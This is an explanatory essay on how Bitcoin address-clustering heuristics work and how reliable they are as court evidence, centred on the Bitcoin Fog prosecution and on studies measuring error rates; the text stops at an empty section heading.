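# How reliable blockchain clustering evidence is when AI agents can manipulate the trail

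## How Bitcoin addresses are grouped and given names

Address clustering sorts the addresses on a blockchain, the public ledger of payments in a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin, into groups that each appear to have one owner. Investigators need it because addresses carry no names and one person can have any number of them. They try to link each group, called a cluster, to a real person or company, and they follow its money. Courts have convicted people partly on such evidence.

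The reliability of clusters as evidence is disputed. The links within a cluster are inferred largely from the habits of people and of the software that makes payments for them. These habits can change, and people can fake them. The clustering methods were developed when the habits were human, but AI agents, meaning AI systems that act with little or no human approval of each step, can now hold wallets and make payments.

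### Keys, addresses and change

Owning bitcoin in practice means knowing a secret number, the private key. A user picks the key from 2^256 possibilities without needing anyone's permission. Software then computes an address from it, using a calculation that nobody knows how to reverse. The address is safe to publish, like a bank account number, but spending the money requires the key. Most people use a program called a wallet to handle all this. Many wallets derive every new key from a single master key, which makes it simple to spread funds over many addresses that outsiders cannot easily connect (Schnoering, Porthaux and Vazirgiannis, 2024, *Assessing the Efficacy of Heuristic-Based Address Clustering for Bitcoin*).

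The ledger records outputs rather than balances. An output is an amount of bitcoin that only the private key of a particular address can unlock. A transaction uses up existing outputs, which are its inputs, and creates new ones. Like a banknote, an output must be handed over whole, and the payer takes back change. In *Bitcoin*, the founding paper, the pseudonymous and still unidentified Satoshi Nakamoto (2008) expected an ordinary transaction to have one large input or several small ones, and at most two outputs, the payment and the change. If the inputs add up to slightly more than the outputs, the difference is a fee for the miner, the operator whose computer adds the transaction to the ledger.

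Suppose somebody has 0.6 bitcoin at address A1 and 0.5 at A2, and owes a shop 1.0. Neither amount is enough alone, so the wallet spends both, pays the shop at its address S, and sends the remaining 0.0999 to a new address, A3. Some days later, the wallet combines the money at A3 with 0.3 that a friend once sent to A4, and pays the person's rent to the landlord at L.

```
T1:  A1 (0.6)    + A2 (0.5)  ->  S (1.0) + A3 (0.0999)   fee 0.0001
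T2:  A3 (0.0999) + A4 (0.3)  ->  L (0.3998)              fee 0.0001
```

An outsider sees the amounts, the times and six unlabelled addresses. Nothing in the ledger marks A3 as change or links A1 to A4.

### The common-input heuristic

The computers that maintain the ledger accept a transaction only if every input has a valid signature, which can be made only with the private key of that input's address. Whoever assembled T1 therefore had to obtain signatures for both A1 and A2. The common-input heuristic (also called co-spend or multi-input) is the further inference that A1 and A2 have the same owner.

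When one transaction spends from several addresses, a common heuristic assigns them all to one owner. This is a guess based on effort. Schnoering and colleagues argue that a single owner can compute all the signatures alone, while several owners have to find each other and coordinate, so one owner is the more reasonable guess. In *A Fistful of Bitcoins*, Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues (2013) judged the heuristic quite safe because separate owners "would need to reveal their private keys to each other". That reason is wrong, since strangers can each sign for their own input and exchange only the signatures. People do build joint transactions this way, some of them to defeat the heuristic.

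Before the network was running, Nakamoto (2008) recommended a new key pair for each transaction but conceded that transactions with several inputs "necessarily reveal that their inputs were owned by the same owner". "Necessarily" is too strong, for the reason just given. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering*, Harrigan and Fretter (2016) think highly of the heuristic but call its assumption "not true in the general case".

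The heuristic can group addresses that were never spent together. If one transaction spends A and B and another spends B and C, then A, B and C form one cluster. Reid and Harrigan (2011) applied this method in *An Analysis of Anonymity in the Bitcoin System*, which Bitcoin Magazine's *The Scroll* takes to be the earliest published academic study of the subject. They linked any two public keys (in effect, addresses) that some transaction had spent together, and counted each connected group as one user. The ledger up to 12 July 2011 contained 1,253,054 keys. The method produced 86,641 groups of two or more keys and left 795,037 keys, nearly two thirds, ungrouped. Dorit Ron and Adi Shamir later analysed a snapshot of the entire ledger and, according to Bitcoin Magazine, found an entity with 156,722 addresses, which they identified as the exchange Mt. Gox.

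In the example, the common-input heuristic groups the addresses into {A1, A2} and {A3, A4}, and leaves S and L on their own. If the payer later spends a second payment received at A2 in the same transaction as one received at A4, the two clusters merge. Harrigan and Fretter found that clusters mostly grow when a large cluster absorbs an address or two at a time. Two large clusters rarely merge, and the researchers suggest that when they do, the heuristic may be wrong.

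### Guessing the change

The common-input heuristic links few addresses when a payer sends change to a new address each time and seldom combines addresses. Even in the example, it splits one person's money into two clusters. A change heuristic is a rule for guessing which output returned to the payer, so that the analyst can add that output's address to the payer's cluster. Elli Androulaki and four co-authors set out an early version in 2013 and called change addresses "shadow addresses". Their rule assumed that people rarely pay two recipients in one transaction. By the time Meiklejohn and colleagues published that same year, mining pool payouts and bets on gambling sites routinely violated that assumption.

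Meiklejohn and colleagues built their own rule on freshness. An output address counts as the change if

- it has never appeared on the ledger before,
- every other output address in the transaction has appeared before,
- no output goes back to one of the input addresses, and
- the transaction is not one that issues new coins to a miner.

If the shop in T1 prints the same address S on all its invoices, S has a history and A3 has none, so the rule picks A3 as the change address. The payer's cluster becomes {A1, A2, A3}, which overlaps {A3, A4}, so all four addresses form one cluster. If the shop instead issues a new address for every order, S and A3 are both fresh, and the rule gives no answer. If the shop does this and the payer's wallet sends the change to an address it has used before, S is the only fresh output, so the rule picks S and puts the payer and the shop in one cluster.

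Amounts can also help tell a payment from change, because people often choose round prices. In satoshis, the smallest unit (a hundred millionth of a bitcoin), the shop, S, received 100,000,000 and A3 received 9,990,000. The first amount ends in eight zeros and the second in four, which suggests that S got the payment and A3 the change. Since many people think in dollars, Schnoering and colleagues adjust for the exchange rate. They look for outputs that are multiples of 10^i satoshis, where i is the whole-number part of log10(x/p), p is the price of one satoshi in dollars, and x is a small sum such as one dollar. At $100,000 a bitcoin, p is 0.001 and i is 3, so they look for multiples of 1,000 satoshis.

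T1's two inputs also suggest that S is not the change. If S were the change, the payment would have been 0.0999, which the 0.5 at A2 would have covered alone, so a sensible wallet would not have added A1. Möser and Narayanan (2021) tested this rule in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, along with another which assumes that a wallet usually sends change to the same address format it spends from. Both rules can be wrong, the second when someone upgrades their software.

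Of the 26 rules that Möser and Narayanan tested, 17 rely on the habits of particular wallet programs, which analysts call fingerprints. For example, every transaction has a field named locktime, which can postdate it. According to Bitcoin Magazine, some wallets always leave this field at zero, while others fill in a recent value. If T1 and T2 both have a zero there and the transaction that later spends S has a recent value, the money at S has probably passed to someone who uses different software, which leaves A3 as the change. Each fingerprint covers only some transactions, and habits shift as developers update their programs, so the two researchers trained a classifier to weigh the rules together.

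Meiklejohn and colleagues noted that the common-input rule relies on a property of the Bitcoin protocol, while their change rule relies on how people were using Bitcoin in 2013. They warned that the change rule was not robust against "changing (or adversarial) patterns".

### Following a peel chain

An analyst can follow money a long way by repeatedly guessing which output is change. Someone with a large output pays a small sum from it, and the remainder goes to a new change address. The next payment comes from that remainder, and the process sometimes continues for thousands of hops. Meiklejohn and colleagues called this a peeling chain, and "peel chain" is now also common. Mining pools produce such chains when paying their members, exchanges when processing withdrawals, and thieves when disposing of stolen coins in modest amounts. At each hop, the analyst decides which output is the change,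 records the other as a payment, and moves on to the transaction that spends the change.

The researchers traced bitcoin from an address beginning 1DkyBEKt, which at its height held 5% of all the bitcoin in existence. Most observers connected it with Silk Road, an online market for illegal drugs. Its holder began emptying it in August 2012. The final withdrawal sent 158,336 bitcoin to one address. From there it was split into two parts of 50,000 and one of 58,336, each of which started a chain of transactions. The researchers followed each chain for 100 hops. Of the 300 payments they found along the way, 54 went to exchanges, the businesses that swap bitcoin for ordinary money.

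If each of a hundred guesses in a row were right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that all of them were right would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. Real hops are not independent, though, and this can help. When one program makes all the payments, the hops look alike, and a break in the pattern stands out. Kappos, Yousaf and colleagues (2022) designed a heuristic around such chains in *How to Peel a Million*, treating each chain as many transactions by a single entity.

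### Owner, name and trail

*Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (Schnoering, Bresson and Vazirgiannis, 2026) defines clustering as grouping one user's addresses "without necessarily identifying said user". Attaching a name, which is called attribution, requires information from outside the ledger. Reid and Harrigan found some of it in forum signatures and on Twitter, where people had posted their own addresses, and some on a website that gave away small amounts of bitcoin and published the recipients' IP addresses. They also pointed out that shops and exchanges hold their customers' names and bank details, which police can ask for.

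Meiklejohn and colleagues made 344 transactions with exchanges, wallet services, gambling sites and vendors. Since they knew their own side of each transaction, they could label the other side, which gave them 1,070 addresses labelled by hand. Clustering then spread the labels to more than 1.8 million addresses. It spreads mistakes in the same way, since one wrong label or link puts the name on everything in the cluster.

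A result of this kind therefore involves three claims, which people often confuse. The claim that A1 and A2 share an owner is an inference from the common-input heuristic. The claim that S belongs to the shop is an attribution, which depends on outside evidence such as an invoice. The claim that T1 moved 1.0 bitcoin to S needs no heuristic, because the ledger records the transfer.

Tracing, which means following funds from one transaction to the next, soon depends on assumptions. Treating the 0.0999 at A3 as still in the payer's hands is a change guess. The ledger also does not pair inputs with outputs. Suppose the 0.6 at A1 was stolen and the 0.5 at A2 was honestly earned. The shop received 1.0, of which at most 0.5 can have come from A2, so at least 0.5 of the stolen money went to the shop. Where the other 0.1 went cannot be determined from the ledger, so any answer depends on a convention.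 Tracing also becomes unreliable at an exchange, where customers' money goes into a common pool and the money that comes out may belong to someone else.

The 1DkyBEKt case shows that payments from an address can be traced without knowing who owns it. The clustering tied the address to Silk Road, but some people thought it belonged to the man behind Bitcoin Savings & Trust, a large Ponzi scheme. The trail to the exchanges was the same either way. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis did not reveal the owner, and they looked to an exchange, perhaps under subpoena, to name the person who held the receiving account.

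Meiklejohn and colleagues define the controller of an address as the party expected to make transactions from it. A wallet service controls every address it generates, although the money there belongs to its customers. A cluster can therefore be correct about who controls the addresses without showing who owned the money.

### Counting the errors

Checking a clustering requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of who owns which addresses. The example specifies that the payer owns A1 to A4 and the shop owns S. The landlord's address is not used here. The payer's four addresses form six pairs, so there are six true links to find.

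| Method | Clusters of two or more | Links made | Right | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common input alone | {A1, A2}, {A3, A4} | 2 | 2 | 100% | 33% |
| With the correct change guess | {A1, A2, A3, A4} | 6 | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| With the wrong change guess | {A1, A2, S}, {A3, A4} | 4 | 2 | 50% | 33% |

Precision is the share of a method's links that are correct, and recall is the share of true links that the method finds. The false discovery rate is the share of the method's links that are wrong, or 100% minus precision, so it is 50% in the last row. Using common input alone causes a false split, which leaves one owner's addresses in separate clusters. The wrong change guess causes a false merge, which puts different owners' addresses in the same cluster.

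Published error rates are easy to misread because researchers divide by different totals. For example, a cautious rule might examine 1,000 transactions, each with one payment and one change output, name the change in 100 of them, and get 5 wrong. Its false discovery rate is 5 in 100, or 5%. Its false positive rate, in the usual statistical sense, is the share of all payments it mistook for change, which is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%. Möser and Narayanan report false positive rates in this sense. Meiklejohn and colleagues use the same term for the share of their labelled change addresses that turned out wrong, which is a false discovery rate. The false discovery rate is more relevant to someone whose address an analyst has linked to a crime.

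An average can also hide how a false merge affects a particular person. Suppose common input had already put S in a correct cluster of 1,000 shop addresses before the analyst made the wrong guess about T1. The guess then adds A1 and A2 to that cluster. Of the 501,501 pairs of addresses now linked, 2,000 are wrong, so precision is 99.6%. But the payer's address A1 is now linked to 1,001 other addresses, and only the link to A2 is correct.

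Both errors occurred with Mt. Gox. When Meiklejohn and colleagues applied the common-input heuristic alone, the exchange appeared as 20 separate clusters. For a time, Mt. Gox also let customers import their private keys, then moved money from many customers' addresses in single transactions. The exchange signed for all the inputs, as the heuristic assumes, but different people had controlled the addresses until then, so the customers' earlier payments were also included in the exchange's cluster. That cluster had more than 10 million addresses when Harrigan and Fretter analyzed it.

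Guesses about change addresses can cause similar errors even without such an unusual service. An early version of the freshness rule put Mt. Gox, Silk Road, the wallet service Instawallet and the payment company BitPay into a single cluster of 1.6 million keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues traced some of the false links to wallets that had used the same change address twice within a short time, which made the shop's address look like the fresh one in the second transaction. They tightened the rule but still had to remove a few false links by hand.

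## The case for relying on clustering evidence and the case against

The fullest argument over clustering evidence so far took place in the prosecution of Roman Sterlingov, a Swedish national whom US prosecutors accused of running Bitcoin Fog. The service was a mixer, which pools customers' bitcoin and pays them back out of the pool so that outsiders cannot easily match withdrawals with deposits. *Sterlingov Appeal*, an article by L33tz and Baydakova on the news site The Rage, which sympathises with the defence, reports that the government put Bitcoin Fog's turnover at close to $336 million, of which $78 million was linked to darknet markets such as Silk Road. A jury in Washington convicted Sterlingov in March 2024, and he was sentenced to twelve and a half years. He says he was a customer of the service and never its operator.

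To show which addresses belonged to Bitcoin Fog, the prosecutors relied on Reactor, a program made by the tracing company Chainalysis. Their experts used it to assign more than 900,000 addresses to the mixer. Two of those experts, Luke Scholl of the FBI and Elizabeth Bisbee of Chainalysis, defended the program. Scholl was the lead tracing analyst for the Justice Department's cryptocurrency enforcement team, and Bisbee had come to Chainalysis from the Drug Enforcement Administration. Sterlingov's lawyer, Tor Ekeland, told a hearing in September 2023 that Reactor was "junk science that doesn't belong in a federal court", according to Accounting Today's *Wall Street backed crypto tracer under attack ahead of trial*.

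### Keys and habits

Reactor groups addresses in three ways, according to the lawyer Schwinger's (2024) account of the trial judge's opinion in *When blockchain analytics meet the 'Daubert' test*. The first is the common-input heuristic. The second is behavioural. Chainalysis makes test payments to addresses it knows belong to a service, notes distinctive features of the service's transactions, such as their size in bytes or locktime, and then uses an algorithm to collect other addresses whose transactions fit the pattern. The third, which the company calls intelligence, consists of leaked data, court documents, lists that exchanges share, and merges that staff make by hand when a service changes wallets. The experts made little use of intelligence in this case.

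The prosecution's argument for the common-input heuristic is that every input to a transaction needs a signature, so one party probably controls all the input addresses. This argument suits a mixer well. Prosecutors counted about 521,000 deposits and 693,000 withdrawals at Bitcoin Fog, and a service that makes that many payouts from a pool of small deposits will keep combining them, linking more of its addresses each time.

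The long-standing objection is that several people can sign one joint transaction, known as a coinjoin. Judge Randolph Moss, who presided at the Bitcoin Fog trial, acknowledged that coinjoins undermine the assumption of a single owner, in a ruling quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. But Bitcoin Fog took custody of its customers' money, so it did not need their signatures to mix it. The two sides hardly disagreed about the common-input heuristic, which the defence's own expert, Jonelle Still of the rival tracing firm CipherTrace, accepted was "highly reliable".

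They did disagree about the behavioural method, which Still called "error-prone". The judge doubted her on this because her employer was developing a version of the same method. That seems a weak reply, since a company may think an approach promising and still think its competitor does it badly. A better reply is that a general change rule has to work for every wallet, whereas a rule tuned to one service can be tested on transactions known to be that service's. But two services that run the same wallet software may leave the same traces, and the rule would then group both together. Chainalysis lists peel chains and change addresses among its behavioural heuristics, so the warning that Meiklejohn and colleagues gave about their own change rule applies here too.

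The reliability of the cluster therefore depends largely on how many of the 900,000 addresses were included only because of a behavioural rule. The dispute over the behavioural method doesn't matter for addresses that common input also ties to the cluster.

### Leaving addresses out

Bisbee testified that she did not know of "a single false positive" from Reactor, and that its results were if anything "underinclusive", because Chainalysis adds an address only when it is confident. In a small example of this from the prosecution, FBI agents sent money through Bitcoin Fog undercover, and investigators traced those payments by hand and attributed five addresses to the mixer. Reactor's Bitcoin Fog cluster included only four of the five.

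Reactor had 100% precision and 80% recall on these payments, which is the pattern to expect from a cautious tool. But the sample is tiny. A tool that was wrong about half of its addresses would still get four in a row right one time in sixteen.

The argument from caution is also incomplete. Leaving addresses out makes errors less likely, but the number left out does not show how many of the remaining addresses are wrong. It is also unclear how Bisbee would have heard of a false positive. Police and banks see Reactor's clusters, but the people whose addresses are in them ordinarily do not, so those best placed to notice a mistake usually cannot report it.

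Still made the opposite objection, calling the investigation "massively incomplete", according to Schwartz (2024), in *Crypto tracing is revolutionizing crime-fighting, but critics call it a ‘junk science’*. Although a smaller cluster means less money laundered, which favors the defendant, the missing addresses could still matter to the question of who ran the service. They might be the operator's own and might lead to somebody else.

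### Subpoenas and the missing tally

I think the best evidence for Reactor is Scholl's account of his ordinary work, rather than any of the formal tests. He had used the program since 2016. When a trail led to an address that Reactor assigned to an exchange, investigators subpoenaed the exchange, and its records showed whether the address belonged to it. Scholl said that the records consistently agreed with Reactor and that such checks happened daily.

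These checks could have failed. If 5% of Reactor's exchange labels were wrong and an analyst checked 200 of them, the analyst should find about ten errors. If the errors were independent, the chance of finding none would be 0.95^200, or roughly 1 in 28,000. An analyst who sends subpoenas for years would therefore notice if the tool were often wrong.

The prosecution used the checks to support more than they cover. Exchanges answer subpoenas but mixers and darknet markets do not, so daily confirmation of exchange clusters only indirectly supports a cluster like Bitcoin Fog's. Some exchanges also share their addresses with Chainalysis, and when a label came from the exchange itself, the exchange's confirmation adds no new evidence.

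No one kept a count of how often the clustering was right. Moss's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024) concedes that Chainalysis "does not gather and record an error rate in a central location", which was Ekeland's strongest point. Exchanges were already answering subpoenas, so a company or agency that recorded the hits and misses would have had an error rate, at least for exchanges, with little extra work. Instead, the jury heard an experienced witness's impression of the error rate.

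The prosecution could also point to how widely people use these tools. Chainalysis had 1,200 customers at the time, including government agencies in 50 countries. Schwartz found this argument circular, since the agencies' trust was what was in question. Wide use is still some evidence of reliability, because an investigator who follows a wrong label wastes weeks and so has reason to drop a tool that is often wrong. But an investigator can tolerate an occasional bad lead, while a defendant could be wrongly convicted because of one.

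### The figure of 99.9146%

The government offered one accuracy figure for the Reactor program, 99.9146%. It came from a defendant who was confidentially cooperating with prosecutors and had reviewed addresses that Reactor had clustered.

If the total is the number of clustered addresses reviewed, the cooperator confirmed all but 0.0854% of the addresses Reactor listed, which is a kind of address-level precision. This is hard to reconcile with Bisbee never having heard of a false positive, unless the cooperator failed to recognise a few old addresses. At the same rate, a cluster of 900,000 addresses would contain about 770 wrong ones.

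The figure doesn't account for addresses that Reactor missed, so a program that found only a tenth of a service's addresses but got nearly all of those right would score just as well. The figure also depends on what the cooperator compared the list with. A wallet file that contains the keys can confirm the addresses, but memory can't, and a cooperator hoping for a lighter sentence has a reason to agree with the government.

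The smallest sample that gives 99.9146% is 1,171 addresses with one wrong, though the actual sample may have been many times larger. If it was 1,171 addresses drawn at random, the usual 95% confidence interval for the error rate would extend to just under 0.5%, or about 4,300 addresses in a cluster of 900,000.

Even that interval assumes that errors occur one at a time, but a single false merge can add a thousand addresses to a cluster, as happened when Mt. Gox swept its customers' imported keys. For estimating Reactor's error rate, a service with 100,000 addresses is therefore closer to one observation than to 100,000.

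Generalising from the figure would require similar comparisons for a good number of services, chosen before anyone knew the results. The comparisons would need to use the owners' wallet files as ground truth, report results separately for common input and for the behavioural rules, and include the addresses that clustering missed. This is feasible because police seize wallets and servers fairly often.

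Even a good average error rate would be less conclusive than it seems, because it doesn't show whether a particular link is correct. Sterlingov needed to know whether the few links connecting him to Bitcoin Fog were right. It made little difference to him whether 770 or 4,300 of the service's addresses belonged to strangers.

### Checking by hand

Prosecutors and Chainalysis answered the complaint that Reactor is a black box by arguing that the ledger is public, so anyone can check the results without the program. Moss agreed that a person could do this for particular clusters with "a pad of paper, a pencil, and hours of work". In a court filing, Chainalysis (2023) offered to show the defence which behavioural heuristic had put each address in the cluster, and said that none of the defence's experts had explained why the clustering could not be reproduced. Experts on both sides largely reproduced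 it.

Checking 900,000 addresses by hand at one minute each would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. In practice a person checks only a sample, so it matters who picks the sample.

The more serious problem is that a reproducible result can still be wrong. When the freshness rule misidentifies the shop's address as the change address, as it could in the last section's example, anyone who applies the rule by hand will make the same mistake. Checking by hand confirms only that the software followed its rule. Two competing programs that use the same rule will also agree, whether or not the result is right.

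Some manual checks do better because they test one heuristic against another, and the test can fail. An analyst can follow a peel chain until a later address appears as an input in the same transaction as the starting address. If the common-input heuristic holds for that transaction, the money stayed with one owner throughout, and the change guesses in between were very likely right.

The defence also objected that the rules themselves were secret. Chainalysis eventually described its behavioural heuristics in detail, but according to The Volokh Conspiracy, that document did not exist when Scholl and Bisbee prepared their reports, and only the defence's lawyers were allowed to see it. The two experts had therefore vouched for rules after seeing a less detailed account of them. They would reply that they judged the program by its results, as a doctor may trust a blood test without knowing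 the chemistry. That is reasonable when somebody has measured how accurate the results are, but the program's error rate is missing.

Chainalysis used the same gap against the defence. It argued in a filing that inspecting the source code would be pointless unless the defence's expert could first say how to determine "a baseline of accuracy". It was right on that narrow point, because code shows what a rule does, but measuring how often the rule is wrong requires ground truth. But Chainalysis, which sells the program, was in a much better position to establish a baseline than a defendant in jail.

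Like the objection about methods, the objection about peer review is weaker for the common-input heuristic than for Reactor's rules for individual services. Researchers have published on the common-input heuristic since 2011 and mostly approve of it. No journal has reviewed Reactor, and the government answered that rules written for a single service do not suit the usual peer review process. That is true of the individual rules, but it does not explain why Chainalysis could not publish its procedure for writing and testing them.

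### What became of Still's evidence

Ekeland's side relied heavily on Still, CipherTrace's director of investigations. In her 41-page report of August 2023, she called Chainalysis's attributions "unverifiable" and complained that no standards body oversees the tracing companies. In February 2024 Mastercard, which had bought CipherTrace in 2021, withdrew her testimony. It told the court in a letter that her data came from collection practices older than the purchase and was "unverifiable and unauditable". Schwartz writes that the defence tried, without success, to present this as a further example of the whole field's fallibility.

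After the withdrawal, any conclusions she drew by comparing Reactor's clusters with CipherTrace's data should carry no weight. But she also wrote that there is no standards body and no recorded error rate. Those facts do not depend on her data, and the judge also noted the missing error rate in the opinion.

The problem with the defence expert's data also weakens the prosecution's case a little. Schwinger reports that the judge counted the expert's analysis among the things that confirmed Reactor's results. If nobody can audit the data behind that analysis, it can neither confirm nor refute those results. And if CipherTrace, an established tracing company, could not vouch for its own records, it is fair to ask whether other companies could vouch for theirs. But Ekeland is too quick to infer "junk science" from this, because CipherTrace's record-keeping is not evidence about Chainalysis's.

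### Customer or operator

Even if all 900,000 addresses were correct, the defence could argue that the cluster showed only that money had moved between Sterlingov's accounts and Bitcoin Fog, which would also be true if he were a customer. In pretrial testimony he accepted that Reactor had correctly linked the mixer with his accounts. The prosecution took this as confirmation of the software, but it fits his own story equally well.

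To show that Sterlingov ran Bitcoin Fog and was not just a customer, the prosecutors pointed to the purchase of its domain name, which they traced to him through a series of transactions. L33tz and Baydakova write that the trail began when an account in his name at Mt. Gox sent 36 bitcoin to an address outside the exchange. Scholl's chart showed that address as a black piggy bank with a question mark. The funds then went through several hops.

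The exchange's records identify the account holder and the ledger lists the transfers, but neither shows whether the 36 bitcoin still belonged to Sterlingov after they left Mt. Gox. If he had sold them, the later transfers would be someone else's. Tracing ordinarily relies on the assumption that money which moves has not changed hands, and better clustering of Bitcoin Fog's addresses would not fix this weakness.

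The prosecution replied with evidence from outside the blockchain. On the day of the domain purchase, somebody in Gothenburg, where Sterlingov lived, logged in to an account connected with Bitcoin Fog at Liberty Reserve, a payment company that has since closed. On other occasions, the same IP address was used to log in to his personal account and to an account tied to the mixer within about a minute. The government also had forum posts and material found in his possession. The defence answered that the IP address probably belonged to a VPN, a service that lets many people share one address.

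At the appeal hearing in May 2026, a judge asked what made it "likely" that the logins came from the same person, when no witness had given the chance of such an overlap among unrelated users. The judge was asking about IP addresses, but Ekeland had been asking the same question about clusters. The appeals court nevertheless upheld the conviction that September and found the forensic evidence reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

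### Proposals from researchers

A group of computer scientists and lawyers, working mostly in Europe, thinks clustering is useful evidence but objects to how investigators present it.

Michael Fröwis, Thilo Gottschalk and three co-authors made an early proposal of this kind in *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2020). They compared accepted standards for evidence with how investigators use clustering heuristics and attribution tags, the labels that attach names to addresses. They used coinjoins to show how a heuristic can mislead, and turned the legal requirements into a technical framework for sharing such data. For the shop in the running example, a record along these lines would show where the label on S came from, who added it and when, and which rule connected S with each of the other addresses. A court could then throw out one bad label and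 see what else depended on it.

In *Assumptions Underlying Cryptocurrency Deanonymizations* (2022), Dominic Deuber, Viktoria Ronge and Christian Rückert examined papers that attack the anonymity of Bitcoin and of two cryptocurrencies designed for privacy, Monero and Zcash. They extracted the assumptions behind these attacks, many of which the papers had not properly discussed, and found that assumptions about user behaviour were generally the least reliable. They conclude that a finding that depends on such an assumption may be enough to justify a mild investigative measure, but perhaps not one as severe as pretrial detention.

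Both sides in the Bitcoin Fog dispute mostly argued about Reactor as a whole. If the evidence were graded in this way, the government would have to justify separately how it used links from common input, links from a behavioural rule and labels from a leaked file.

*Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymisation*, a later paper by Deuber, Ronge and other colleagues, uses a tool from argumentation theory. An argumentation scheme sets out a common type of inference with all its premises, including those people usually leave unsaid, and adds critical questions that can defeat the inference. A scheme for the addresses A1 and A2 from the last section could read as follows.

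- **Observation:** transaction T1 spends from A1 and A2.
- **Usual premise:** when one transaction spends from several addresses, one party normally controls them all.
- **Conclusion:** unless there is reason to think otherwise, one party controls A1 and A2.
- **Questions:** Does T1 look like a coinjoin? Could a service have signed on behalf of several customers? Does the conclusion concern control of the addresses or ownership of the money? Does anything outside the ledger confirm it?

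The scheme for a change link would need different questions, such as whether the recipient uses a new address for each payment and whether the payer's wallet ever reuses old ones. A lawyer with no training in blockchain analysis could put these questions to a witness. The answers would not give an error rate, and the witness could answer each question with "in my experience, no". But having to answer them would stop the witness from presenting "Reactor attributes this address to Bitcoin Fog" as a single fact.

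In Wired's 2024 article on the case, *The Science of Crypto Forensics Survives a Court Battle*, Sarah Meiklejohn also warned against using clustering on its own. Her 2013 paper gave the field much of its method, so her warning is hard to attribute to a defendant's interests. The prosecutors could accept it too, since they said they had not used clustering alone.

### Where the two sides part

The dispute over clustering in the Bitcoin Fog case depends a good deal on how often the methods err, though much of the argument was about questions that don't settle it, such as whether anyone can rerun the clustering. Scholl and Bisbee believe that false links are very rare because they have hardly ever met one. Ekeland replied that nobody was counting them. If a series of tests against seized wallets found very few false merges, including merges by behavioural rules, little of the defence's general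 objection would remain.

It is harder to say whether corroboration makes up for an unknown error rate. Suppose that, before a trace, 100 people are equally likely to have run a service, and the trace then links one of them to it. Assume the trace is certain to link the real operator and has some fixed probability of wrongly linking any given innocent person. The table gives the probability that the linked person is the operator, both from the trace alone and after adding a second, independent piece of evidence that the person matches, as would one innocent person in 50.

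| Chance that the trace links an innocent person | Trace alone | Trace and second match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 17% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 99.8% |

The trace alone can't support a conclusion unless the error rate is known, because without it the conclusion could be anything from improbable to fairly safe. The error rate matters far less once there is a second match. This is the prosecution's strongest argument, and it explains why Scholl and the prosecutors could be comfortable without a published rate.

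The argument holds only if the second piece of evidence is independent and its error rate is at least roughly known. Often it is not independent, because investigators look for IP records and forum posts only after a trace has given them a name, and if they search through enough of a person's life, they will find some coincidences. In the Bitcoin Fog case, the appeal judge noticed that no witness had given an error rate for the logins. Evidence with an unknown error rate was therefore being used to support other evidence with an unknown error rate, though both rates may well have been small.

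The remaining disagreement is over whether somebody can create a false link on purpose. Every reassurance in Scholl's and Bisbee's testimony comes from cases where, as far as anyone knows, nobody was trying to frame anybody. The common-input heuristic offers some protection, because adding a stranger's address to a cluster requires the stranger's signature. A change rule offers much less. In the running example, the payer sends change to an old address and accidentally makes the shop look like part of the payer's own cluster, but the payer could do this deliberately at the cost of one payment. A subpoena would not expose the trick, because the exchange or the shop would truthfully confirm that the address was its customer's or its own, and the false link between that address and the payer would remain.

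## What tests of the two heuristics have measured

Witnesses in the Bitcoin Fog trial could offer only an impression of how often clustering goes wrong. Researchers have tried to measure it for more than a decade. The main difficulty is that usually only the owner of a set of addresses knows for certain which addresses are in it. Each research group found a different substitute for asking the owners, which accounts for much of the disagreement between their results. Apart from a few tests on coinjoins, the studies count accidental errors, not planted links.

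### Addresses that services had to report

The best ground truth so far comes from regulators. In *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering*, Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026) used lists of addresses that European crypto businesses must legally report. They grouped addresses with the common-input heuristic alone and compared the clusters with the lists on nine established metrics. The results, published in July 2026, at first seem contradictory.

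Among the reported addresses, the heuristic never merged two services, and it linked 71% of address pairs from the same service. But when the researchers assessed the full clusters, including unreported addresses, precision was 0.36 and recall was 0.44. For some services, the heuristic failed almost completely.

An invented example shows how all of this can be true at once. A large exchange reports 100,000 addresses and a small broker reports 1,000. The heuristic puts 84,000 of the exchange's addresses into one cluster, along with 150,000 addresses that nobody reported. It leaves the exchange's other 16,000 addresses and all of the broker's ungrouped.

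| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mergers between the two reporting services | 0 |
| Same-owner pairs linked, among reported addresses | 71% |
| Share of the exchange's cluster that the exchange reported | 36% |
| Share of a service's addresses in its largest cluster, averaged over the two services | 42% |

The 71% recall almost entirely reflects the exchange, whose addresses form about 5 billion pairs. The broker's addresses form only about 500,000, so missing all of those pairs barely changes the figure. Müller and colleagues found this imbalance in their own data, where one large service accounted for the strong result.

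Finding no false merges is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A test on reported addresses can expose a false merge only if it joins two services that both reported. Bitcoin has hundreds of millions of addresses, so an address wrongly added to a cluster will nearly always be one that no service reported.

It is hard to tell who owns the unreported addresses. The service may have left some of its own addresses off its list, in which case the true precision is higher than 0.36. In *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers*, Saggese, Sigmund and colleagues (2026) used a registry of this kind, run by Austria, to study 12 providers. They treat the registry as highly trustworthy but note that it is only as complete as the providers' own disclosures, and they found that it lacked a small number of addresses that probably belonged to Austrian providers.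 Gaps of that size would not explain a precision of 0.36, although the researchers were studying payment flows and did not set out to audit the registry.

The unreported addresses might instead belong to another business whose keys the same party controls. *How to Peel a Million* describes nested services, which operate through accounts at an exchange. The exchange signs transactions for all its customers, so the common-input heuristic puts the nested service and the exchange in one cluster. That cluster correctly groups addresses by signer but wrongly treats two businesses as one. Finally, the addresses might belong to strangers, which is the error that matters most to a defendant. The precision figure alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

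### Why common input works where it does

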